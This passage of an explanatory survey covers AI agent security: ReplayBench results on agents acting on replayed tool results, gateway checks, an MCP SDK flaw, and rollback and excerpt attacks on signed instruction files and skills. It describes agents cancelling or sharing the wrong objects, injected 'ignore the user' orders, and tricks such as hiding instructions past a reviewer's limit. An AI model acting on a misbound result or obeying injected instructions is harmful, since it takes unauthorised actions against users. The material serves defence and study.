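*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a shop's orders. In one task it looks up the status of order 1837, and in a separate task it has to cancel order 2941. During the second task, the software around the agent delivers the genuine, correct status of order 1837, and the agent cancels order 1837.

They call this failure tool-result misbinding. A tool f, called with arguments x in a context C, returns a result r = f(x). The context includes the task, the state of the outside systems and the stage the work has reached. B(r, C) is 1 if r is correctly bound to C and 0 otherwise. A result is always bound to the context that produced it. Misbinding occurs when an agent uses r in another context C′ for which B(r, C′) = 0.

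An attacker or a fault in the agent's software can make an old result turn up in the wrong place, but neither can change its content, bypass the checks on the agent's actions or alter the outside systems directly. Any harm therefore has to come from something the agent does after reading the result.

### How ReplayBench builds a case

Zhi and colleagues built a benchmark, ReplayBench, which combines a scenario, a type of failure and a delivery mechanism in each test case. The 19 scenarios include email, calendars, file sharing, banking, prescriptions, payroll, software releases and smart-home control. Each provides sandboxed tools and a stored state that a program can inspect afterwards. There are four types of failure:

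| Failure type | What reaches the agent | The error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | A result about a different object, from a different task | Acting on that object |
| Stale context | A result from before a relevant change, such as a revoked approval | Acting on a permission that has lapsed |
| Duplicate effect | A result that has already led to a completed action | Repeating the action |
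| Wrong order | Real results in a sequence that does not match events | Acting at a point the workflow does not allow |

The three delivery mechanisms imitate ways in which agent software stores results and brings them back:

- In durable recovery, a database keeps the result and a recovery program later passes it to another task.
- In queue redelivery, the result waits in a message queue until a worker serving another task picks it up.
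- In cache resume, a saved session contains the result and restores it when another task resumes.

In each trial, the first task runs normally and obtains a real result from its own tool call. The test software stores the result and delivers it unchanged when the second task expects a tool result. The agent then continues as normal.

The researchers count how many valid trials reach each of four stages: the old result becomes visible to the agent, the agent attempts a wrong action, the tool accepts the action, and a separate program finds the wrong outcome in the stored state. Their main measure, the final-state error rate, is the share of valid trials that reach the last stage. A rate of zero may mean that the agent saw the old result and ignored it.

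### Eight models in seven scenarios

The main test used the wrong-object failure and durable recovery. It covered eight models, three agent frameworks (software for building agents around a model) and seven scenarios, usually with ten trials for each of the 168 combinations. The mean final-state error rate was 0.649, and in 64 combinations every valid trial ended in an error.

| Model | Combinations (of 21) with an error in every trial | Combinations with no errors | Mean final-state error rate |
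|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17 | 0 | 0.967 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 1 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 0 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 | 0 | 0.843 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 0 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0 | 9 | 0.219 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 19 | 0.019 |

The two combinations in which Claude Opus 5 made errors were both in the security scenario, with a rate of 0.20 in each.

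The choice of model accounted for about 74% of the variation between combinations, the scenario for 6% and the framework for less than 1%. The model's share would be smaller in a set of models more similar than the eight tested. The framework means were close, at 0.686 for LangGraph, 0.655 for the OpenAI Agents SDK and 0.607 for LlamaIndex. The framework could still matter a lot in a particular case. In the email scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash made no errors with LlamaIndex and an error in every trial with the OpenAI Agents SDK.

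Nearly every replayed result reached the agent, and the tools accepted nearly every wrong action the agent attempted. The models therefore differed mainly in whether they acted on a result from another task. Changing the delivery mechanism made little difference. In a smaller test with GPT-5.5, error rates ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 for all three mechanisms.

### What the prompt allowed

The agents could have spotted the mismatch. In one email case, the agent has to verify and send attachment B, but the replayed result is an approval whose file name, query and object identifier all refer to attachment A.

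The prompt for this case makes the error easier to make. It tells the agent to verify attachment B first, but says that if this check is still running and the session already contains an approved object identifier, the agent "may act now using that object_id". The replayed result supplies such an identifier, so an agent that sends attachment A has arguably followed the instruction literally, although the user plainly meant attachment B.

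This permission probably raised the error rates, but it's hard to know by how much without also running the same cases with the permission removed. It also makes the differences between models harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 may be better at noticing misplaced text, or it may give more weight to the file the user named than to a loosely worded exception. In ordinary use, few people would write such an exception, though a company might well tell its agent not to repeat a check that has already succeeded.

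The setting was also visibly artificial. The prompt mentioned a "local sandbox action" and the email tool was called mock_send_email, so a model could reasonably have concluded that a mistake would do no harm.

Ten trials are enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom but give only a rough estimate for each combination. Zhi and colleagues extended four combinations to 30 trials. For GPT-5.5, the error rate rose from 0.80 to 0.93 in email and from 0.70 to 0.87 in file sharing, and stayed at 1.00 in the calendar scenario. For Qwen3.8 Max in file sharing, it rose from 0 to 0.07. Zero errors in ten trials is weak evidence of immunity, since the 95% interval extended to 0.28.

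The test software caused every misdelivery, so the rates measure how often an agent errs after receiving a misplaced result, not how often real software misplaces one.

### Right object, wrong moment

The other three failure types are harder for a model to notice because the result is about the right object. Zhi and colleagues tested them in the file-sharing scenario with all eight models and all three frameworks, giving 24 combinations for each type. Every trial ended in an error in 22 combinations with stale context, 21 with duplicate effects and 21 with the wrong order. Qwen3.8 Max rejected every wrong-object result in this scenario in the main test but failed every trial with the other three types. Claude Opus 5 accounted for several of the exceptions, but judging by the counts, it too failed every trial in at least two of its nine combinations.

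A better model might not have done much better. If an agent sees a genuine approval for the right report and no sign that the owner has since revoked it, its evidence is the same as it would be for an ordinary approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about identical evidence applies here, as it does to Maria's forwarded thread.

Zhi and colleagues also report a mean error rate of 0.989 on the full benchmark. This is not comparable with the 0.649 above, because they ran the full benchmark only with GPT-5.5 and LlamaIndex, a susceptible model tested mostly on cases that nearly every model fails. The lower figure also includes the two most resistant models. Of the full benchmark's 228 combinations of scenario, failure type and mechanism, 171 belong to the three harder failure types, and all of these had an error rate of 1.00. The other 57, with the wrong-object failure, averaged 0.954,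 partly because the 12 scenarios left out of the main test all had rates of 1.00 too.

### What explicit cues achieved

The researchers tried several ways of making the mismatch easier to notice, using GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex and the wrong-object failure.

The first comparison varied how similar the two tasks were. In email, the agent rejected every replayed result that came from a calendar check instead of an attachment check. In file sharing, it accepted even a payee verification as permission to share a report, and the error rate stayed at 1.00. The similarity of the two objects made no clear difference.

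They then added three fields to the result, for its age, a period number and the version of the state it described. These fields reduced the error rate from 1.00 to 0.60 for very old results, but it stayed at 1.00 for fresh or moderately old ones. This is unsurprising, because an accurate "fresh" label gives the agent no reason to doubt an approval that belongs to another report.

Telling the agent directly that the earlier authorisation had been revoked worked better, cutting the error rate from 1.00 to 0.20. Telling it only that the resource had changed had no effect. In one run the agent wrote that the authorisation had been revoked, then stopped. In another it received the same kind of notice but did not mention it and shared the wrong file.

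A model that resists prompt injection may still act on a replayed result. In email and file-sharing scenarios, Zhi and colleagues compared unaltered replayed results with ones that also contained an order to ignore the user and act on the other task's object. DeepSeek V4 Pro never obeyed the order but acted on the unaltered result in every trial. GLM-5.3 also never obeyed the order, but acted on the unaltered result in 60% of email trials and 80% of file-sharing trials. GPT-5.5 was vulnerable to both. The order was crude, so these results are weak evidence that the models would resist better attacks, but Louck and colleagues saw a similar contrast between orders and false statements. A replayed result is even harder to reject than a false statement because every statement in it is true.

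*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) studies a milder version of the problem, in which an old tool result is still in the agent's own conversation. A user might ask for a stock price and later ask for it again, and the agent must decide whether to reuse the old result or make a new call. The researchers collected human judgements on 5,592 such conversations with varying time gaps, and kept the 3,016 on which people clearly preferred one choice.

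They tested 18 models and scored them so that random guessing gave 50%. Without timestamps on the messages, the best model scored just above 55%, as expected, since the models had no way of knowing the time. With timestamps, none scored more than 65%. Most models called tools more often, whether or not people wanted a fresh check. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples substantially helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few others, and further training greatly improved the small open models that received it. A timestamp doesn't stop a model from relying on an old result, as an enforced expiry would, and these models made little use of timestamps. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

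The same weakness appears in agents' long-term memory. *STALE* (2026) presents a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with an old memory. It found that a model may recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the newer belief.

### Checks in the tool gateway

Zhi and colleagues also moved the decision out of the model. They put three checks into the tool gateway, the code that passes results to the agent and the agent's actions to the tools, and tried a simpler check for comparison.

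| Check | What the gateway compares | When it stops a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Call-ID binding | The identifier of the call that produced the result, and the call now waiting for an answer | Before the agent sees the result |
| One-shot ticket | A ticket issued for one session and one use, and the record of used tickets | When the agent tries to act |
| World-state epoch | The object's version number when the tool answered, and its version now | When the agent tries to act |
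| Object-ID binding (the simpler check) | The object named in the result, and the object of the current task | Before the agent sees the result, for wrong objects only |

Tests of the three main checks with GPT-5.5 and LlamaIndex covered wrong-object replays in email and all four failure types in file sharing. Errors occurred in 70% to 100% of trials without a check and in none with any of the three. The checks did not improve the model's judgement. With tickets or epochs, it still attempted the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials, but the gateway refused it.

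A ticket works much like an entry in the nonce registry for payment mandates. The epoch is closer to an expiry, but it depends on events instead of a clock. When somebody revokes an approval or cancels an order, the gateway raises the object's version number, which immediately makes every earlier result about that object useless. This is more precise than a time limit, but it works only if every relevant change raises the number.

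The object-ID check stopped the wrong-object replays but accepted the forbidden action in all ten trials of each other type of replay. The check is equivalent to an audience field without a nonce or an expiry.

The three main checks also allowed legitimate work to continue in every valid trial. After the checks blocked the replay, the researchers switched it off and let the agent run a new verification of the correct object and finish its task. The checks refused no legitimate action in this phase, but the researchers excluded trials in which the phase did not complete, which makes a perfect recovery rate easier to achieve. They also tested recovery only through a new verification. Companies store results partly so that an agent can continue after a crash without repeating its work, and the test doesn't show whether a gateway would accept a stored result that belongs to the interrupted task.

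*ACRFence* (2026) addresses this by recording every irreversible tool call in a log. When an agent restarts from a checkpoint and tries to make a call again, a small language model compares the new call with the log. If only details such as the request number differ, the agent receives the recorded answer and the tool doesn't run again. If the recipient differs, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. Developers don't have to label every field by hand, but the method relies on a model to judge which differences reflect intent. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), the evidence for the threat consists of a proof of concept and a survey of reported issues.

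The checks in ReplayBench added little overhead because the code already specified which object each task was about. Requests in ordinary language often don't identify the object clearly. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested requests such as "email Alex about the launch" in companies with more than one Alex. Across 60 tasks and five models, agents that acted directly always chose the right tool, but acted on the wrong person, file or account in 24% to 26% of runs. Gates that required a clearly identified target eliminated these errors, but agents completed fewer tasks directly because they stopped to ask when a name was ambiguous. A gateway can reject an approval for the wrong report only after someone has determined which report the user meant.

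### Responses sent to the wrong client

Zhi and colleagues cite two reports of real software that mixed up results. In the first, a developer reported that LangGraph.js, a framework for agents, had carried state from one conversation thread into another, which affected later tool calls. The second is CVE-2026-25536, a vulnerability in the official TypeScript library (SDK) for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

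GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), the security advisory on the flaw, explains how a correct response could go to the wrong client. Each client numbers its requests, and the SDK's standard client starts at 0 and counts up. The server's "transport", the object that handles connections, keeps a list of which connection is waiting for which number. If a developer used one transport for several clients, this could happen:

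1. Client A sends request 3, and the transport notes that the answer to request 3 goes to A.
2. Client B also sends a request numbered 3 before A has its answer, and the transport overwrites the note with B's connection.
3. The tool finishes A's request, and the transport sends the answer to B.

This can happen without an attacker when two clients are working at the same time. The advisory also describes a related fault: when several clients share one server object, progress messages and questions that a tool sends while working could reach the wrong client, and in some cases final answers could too. Servers that created new objects for each request or session were safe.

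OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10. Version 1.26.0 fixed it in February 2026 by raising an error when a developer reuses the objects in this way. In April, GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warned that older versions of the mcp-handler package accepted the faulty SDK, so clients working at the same time could share tool results and authentication details.

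GitHub classifies the flaw mainly as a data leak and describes no case in which an agent acted on somebody else's result. The flaw still shows that ordinary software can deliver a genuine result to the wrong reader without an attacker. The clients' request numbers repeat too easily, like sequence numbers that restart in every session, so client B would accept the answer numbered 3. Call-ID binding therefore needs an identifier that is unique across all clients, such as a long random value, or a check that also includes the session.

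## Signed instruction files read late, in part or elsewhere

A tool result answers one call, so software can tie it to that call with a unique identifier. Authors write other signed texts for every reader and expect agents to read them many times. Examples are a company's security policy, the instruction file that developers keep in a code repository for their agents, and an agent skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of work. The audience field of such a text can contain little more than "all our agents". A nonce would be a mistake, because the verifier would reject the text the second time an agent read it.

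Suppose the finance director's company signs a file of standing instructions for its agents. Version 3 contains these passages:

- "Pay invoices under $5,000 without a second approval."
- "The next two rules apply only during an incident that the security team has declared. Disable two-factor login for responders. Restore it within an hour of the end of the incident."
- "Anyone who can edit this repository may change the supplier list."

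After the company pays the supplier twice, it drops the first passage and signs version 4.

### An old version served as the current one

The signature on version 3 is still valid, so anyone who controls a server or cache between the company and its agents can keep delivering that version, and the agents will keep paying small invoices without a second approval.

Software publishers have the same problem when they fix a security flaw and an attacker keeps supplying the flawed release. The Update Framework, a 2009 design for securing software updates, grew out of research that found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The Update Framework's *Security* defines the two main attacks. In a rollback attack, the client receives files older than those it has already seen. In a freeze attack, it keeps receiving the files it already has, so it never learns that newer ones exist.

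The framework adds signed records about the files without changing the files. Each record has a version number and an expiry date, and four roles with separate keys sign the records.

| Role | What its record contains | What the record achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that clients should accept for every role | The publisher can replace a stolen key |
| Targets | The size and hash of each file | The client gets exactly the right bytes |
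| Snapshot | The version number of every targets record | An attacker cannot combine records from different dates |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot record | The client can tell whether its information is recent |

When the company publishes version 4 of its instructions, its targets record might go from number 7 to 8, its snapshot record from 12 to 13 and its timestamp record from 40 to 41. An agent's software then updates in five steps:

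1. It brings its root record up to date one version at a time. Enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones must have signed each version, and the last one must not have expired.
2. It downloads the timestamp record and checks the signature. The record's number must be higher than the last one it accepted, the snapshot number in it must not have fallen, and the record must not have expired.
3. It downloads the snapshot record and compares it with the hash in the timestamp record. No targets record may have a lower number than before, and none may have disappeared.
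4. It downloads the targets record and checks its number, signature and expiry.
5. It downloads the instruction file and compares its size and hash with the targets record.

An attacker who sends the old file with the new records fails at step 5. An attacker who sends the old file with the old records fails at step 2 if the software has already accepted timestamp record 41. Otherwise, he can keep sending record 40 until it expires. The company therefore gives each timestamp record a short life and has a program sign new ones frequently. If each record lasts one day, the attacker can hide version 4 for a day at most. DKIM lets receivers ignore a signature's expiry, but the framework forbids clients to trust an expired record.

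In the specification as it stood in April 2024, if the software receives the same timestamp record again, the update procedure ends without an error before the expiry check. If software follows only this procedure, an attacker could repeat an expired record until the root record expires, which may be years later. The general rule against trusting expired files prevents this only if the software also checks the expiry of the record it already holds. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* describes a related flaw in the framework's Go implementation, whose faulty rollback checks let a remote attacker force clients to install older versions.

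Rollback protection also depends on the agent remembering which version numbers it has accepted. An agent that starts in a fresh container for every task has no such record, so only the expiry dates protect it.

Frequent signing requires keeping the timestamp key on a connected machine, and every client stops updating if the signing program fails. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls frequent signing by far the most controversial part of the framework, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. That may be right for software, but a company that has just withdrawn a permission to pay invoices has a stronger reason to want every agent to know within a day.

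### When standing instructions expire

The framework reports an expired record and leaves the response to the software that uses it. This decision matters for an agent because a file of standing instructions contains both permissions and prohibitions. Discarding an expired permission to pay small invoices makes the agent more cautious, but discarding an expired rule that every new bank account needs a phone call makes it less cautious. An attacker could remove that rule just by blocking updates until it expires.

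It is safer for code to prevent irreversible actions until the agent has a current file. Blocking updates then stops payments, which is a nuisance but does not lose money. The company should also keep its most important prohibitions in the code that makes payments, where they do not expire.

Renewal can also become a formality. A program that signs a new timestamp record every hour confirms that version 4 is still the latest, but nobody may have reread version 4. The targets record needs its own expiry, and a person should reread the instructions before renewing that record.

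### Skill registries in 2026

Agent skills are the standing instructions that spread most widely. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 65,175 listings in June on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, up from 33,399 in March. Registries commonly give skills version numbers, but few sign them, and users can usually still install old versions.

In March, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) still listed a signing protocol for skills as future work. In June, *skills registry threat models* (2026) reported that signed proof of a skill's origin was mostly absent, and that some registries offered it for plugins but not for skills. The same survey reported that in most skill formats, "version" means whatever a repository's main branch contains when somebody fetches it. Lockfiles, which record what a user has installed, typically store a name and a version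 but no hash, so a later install from the same entry can produce different bytes.

OpenClaw's *CLI* documents ClawHub's command-line tool. GitHub (2026) launched a preview of its command `gh skill` in April. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how to check the skills that NVIDIA signs.

| | ClawHub | `gh skill` | NVIDIA's signed skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The documentation describes hashes for plugins and no signing of skills | None required, but each installed copy records its repository and a hash of its folder | Covers the whole skill folder |
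| Version by default | The latest | The latest tagged release, or else the current main branch | The check does not look at versions |
| Old versions | Stay in the version history | A user can install any tag or commit | A signed old copy still passes |

NVIDIA's check needs only the folder, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and the instructions include no step for finding out whether NVIDIA has replaced or withdrawn the release. The check shows who signed the folder, but it would accept a rollback to an older signed release. For ClawHub, skills.sh reproduces commands that move an installed skill to a version the user names.

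Old versions have legitimate uses. According to iFLYTEK, its SkillHub lets a publisher point the label "latest" at an earlier release when a new one has serious faults. The Update Framework allows a return to an earlier release without weakening its rollback check, because its version numbers apply to the records, not the files. The publisher signs a new targets record that has a higher number and lists the old file's hash.

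Users also freeze skills on purpose. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends pinning a skill to one version so that a compromised update does not spread automatically. `gh skill` skips pinned skills when it updates, and GitHub writes that people who pin to an immutable release are "fully protected". Pinning protects them against someone altering that release, but they miss every correction, including the removal of a dangerous instruction, until they change the pin.

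Withdrawing a skill is the weakest part of the process. On ClawHub, an owner who deletes a skill hides it and reserves its name for 30 days. *skills registry threat models* warns that if a registry later releases a name, attackers know when they can take it over, and that removing an entry from a list of repositories does not protect people who already have a copy. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, requires the software to check that a skill's signed manifest has not expired and is not on a revocation list. The software would have to repeat that check whenever it loads the skill, since a check at installation cannot detect a later withdrawal.

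### One passage of a signed policy

The current version can also mislead an agent that reads only part of it. Many agents read long documents through a retrieval program, which cuts them into passages and gives the model those that best match the question. Suppose someone claiming to be a responder tells the company's IT agent that he cannot log in. The program returns "Disable two-factor login for responders" without the preceding sentence, which limits the rule to declared incidents. The agent then turns off the second login step even though no incident has been declared.

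The software may have just checked the signature on the whole file, which proves that the company signed a file containing the sentence. But the company signed a conditional instruction, "if the security team has declared an incident, disable two-factor login", which does not tell anyone to disable two-factor login when no incident has been declared. If the passage arrives without the rest of the file, the verifier cannot check the signature, because the hash of one sentence differs from the hash of the file.

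Signing each sentence separately would make matters worse, because anyone could then leave out the condition and present the rest, with valid signatures, as complete.

Most agent software puts the short description of every installed skill into the model's prompt each time, and loads the full instructions only when the agent uses the skill. The model therefore sees a description such as "disables two-factor login for responders" even when it hasn't seen the conditions in the full instructions. Reviewers can also read only part of a skill. *skills registry threat models* gives the example of an automatic reviewer that processes only the first ten thousand characters, so an attacker puts the malicious instruction just after that point.

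### Excerpts that the author allows

Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng (2002) proposed signatures for excerpts in *Content Extraction Signatures*, first presented in 2001. Alice signs a document, and Bob, who holds it, produces a signature for selected parts. Cathy can then verify that these parts come from Alice without seeing what Bob removed. A student could show an employer her marks from a signed transcript without revealing her age.

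Salted hashes are enough to illustrate the idea. Call the three sentences of the incident rule m₁, m₂ and m₃. The company picks a random value rᵢ, the salt, for each sentence and computes

**cᵢ = Hash( rᵢ, mᵢ )**

It then signs the three hashes together with a list A of the excerpts it permits:

**signature = Sign( c₁, c₂, c₃, A )**

To pass on some of the sentences, the holder sends them and their salts, along with the hashes of the other sentences, the list A and the signature. The verifier recomputes the hashes of the sentences it received, checks the signature over all three hashes and the list, and looks up the excerpt in A. Without a missing sentence's salt, a reader cannot test a guess at that sentence against its hash.

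Three sentences allow seven possible excerpts, counting the complete rule. The company might permit only the complete rule and the three excerpts that omit m₂, the instruction to disable the login step. If somebody presents m₂ alone, the signature still verifies because the hashes are genuine, but the verifier refuses the excerpt because it is not in the list A. A verifier that skips the list protects the company no better than one that accepts separately signed sentences.

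A long policy document has too many possible excerpts to list one by one. In *A Hierarchical Extraction Policy for content extraction signatures*, Bull, Squire and Zheng (2004) proposed structuring the extraction policy as a hierarchy, which suits documents made of chapters and clauses.

The author still has to foresee which omissions would mislead. She may tie the instruction to its condition but forget an exception forty pages later, such as a rule that contractors never count as responders. The scheme also covers only exact excerpts. If the agent summarises the policy in its own memory, the summary has no signature, and the model may have left out the condition.

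A company that runs its own agents can more simply rewrite the rule so that each sentence includes any condition that applies to it: "While the security team has an incident open, disable two-factor login for the responders named in that incident." Any program that retrieves this sentence also retrieves its condition. Extraction signatures are more useful when an excerpt goes to an outsider who does not have, or is not allowed to see, the rest.

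### What the director signed

An agent can read a complete, current instruction file and still misunderstand it if the file was written for a different project. For example, a developer might copy a signed file containing the sentence "Anyone who can edit this repository may change the supplier list" into another project. "This repository" now refers to one with forty outside contributors, but the signature is still valid because the text has not changed.

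The philosopher David Kaplan, in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, distinguishes a sentence's character, which is its constant linguistic meaning, from its content, which is what someone says by using it in a particular context. In his example, "I was insulted yesterday", spoken by him on April 21, 1973, has roughly the content that David Kaplan is insulted on April 20, 1973. Another speaker, or Kaplan on another day, would say something different with the same words. In a simpler example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John and Mary both say "I am hungry", John about himself and Mary about herself.

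The character can be understood as a function that takes a context and returns a content:

**content = character( context )**

A signature fixes the words, and in a given language the words fix the character. The content also depends on the context, which the signature does not cover unless the signer writes it into the text. When the finance director signed "Please pay the attached invoice today and skip the second approval this once", she meant to authorise one payment on one day. A month later, with a different invoice attached, her sentence has the same character but a content she never approved.

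A rule that "today" always means the day of signing would work for her email but not for standing instructions. If the company's file tells agents to report problems to the person on call today, "today" means the day of reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indexicals* lists some of the philosophical work on the same question for recorded messages, including cases such as "I am not here now". On an answering machine that sentence is true, because "now" is the time of the call. Anyone writing a signed text has to make clear which context they mean.

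### Three remedies for the director's sentence

The director could replace the context-dependent words with names and dates, refer to files by their hashes, or sign conditions that software checks before anyone acts. The table shows these remedies applied to her sentence and the company's file.

| Words | Absolute terms | Hash of the file | Precondition for code to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "today" | "on 3 March 2026" | No help | The date is 3 March 2026 |
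| "the attached invoice" | "invoice 4471 for $2,300" | Fixes the exact document | The ledger contains invoice 4471 for $2,300 |
| "this once" | "for invoice 4471 only" | No help | Invoice 4471 is unpaid |
| "this repository" | The repository's full name | Fixes one state of its files | The project's address matches the signed name |
| "responders" | A list of people, soon out of date | Fixes an old list | The account is on the open incident's list |

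The director can write her instruction in absolute terms, as Kaplan did when he replaced "I" and "yesterday" with a name and a date. Her sentence becomes "Payments agent of the parent company: pay invoice 4471 for $2,300 on 3 March 2026, and omit the second approval for invoice 4471 only." This wording can replace the audience and expiry fields, as long as each agent knows its own name and the date. She has to make the change before she signs, because an agent that rewrites the instruction after receiving it uses its own context, which caused the original error. For standing instructions this remedy is often worse than the fault, since a phrase like "the person on call today" is meant to refer to different people on different days.

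A hash identifies the invoice more precisely than its number and amount do, but it is unsuitable for anything the author expects to change. If the company's file included the hash of its supplier list, agents would reject every later list, which would have the same effect as a freeze attack. For such files, the company should sign the file's name and let the agent's software find the current version through records like those of The Update Framework. A skill that tells the agent to fetch a web page as it works has neither a hash of the page nor such records, so its signature covers the link but not the page's text.

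Tools that move files can also invalidate their hashes. When `gh skill` installs a skill, it writes the repository, version and folder hash into the skill's main file, so the record of origin travels with the skill. This helps interpret the phrase "this repository", because code can compare the recorded origin with the current project. But it also changes the file, so a skill with a signature over the whole folder, like NVIDIA's, should fail verification after installation unless the verifier first removes the added lines.

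Preconditions work best for enforcing "this once". If the supplier replays the email, code finds that the company has already paid invoice 4471 and refuses to pay it again, even if the verifier has lost its list of used nonces. As with that list, code must check and update the ledger in a single step. Unlike a nonce, a precondition also suits a text that agents read many times, because code can test it each time. For example, "The security team has an incident open" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday without any change to the signature. The version numbers that stopped stale tool results in ReplayBench work in much the same way.

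A precondition is only as reliable as the record it is checked against. An attacker who can open an incident can also switch off two-factor login, so the right to open one needs as much protection as the login. The director's waiver is even harder to check. Code can confirm that invoice 4471 is unpaid and that she may sign waivers, but her instruction also depended on a good reason for skipping the second approval, which she did not write down. If that reason no longer applies when the payment goes out, the check will still pass because every signed condition holds.
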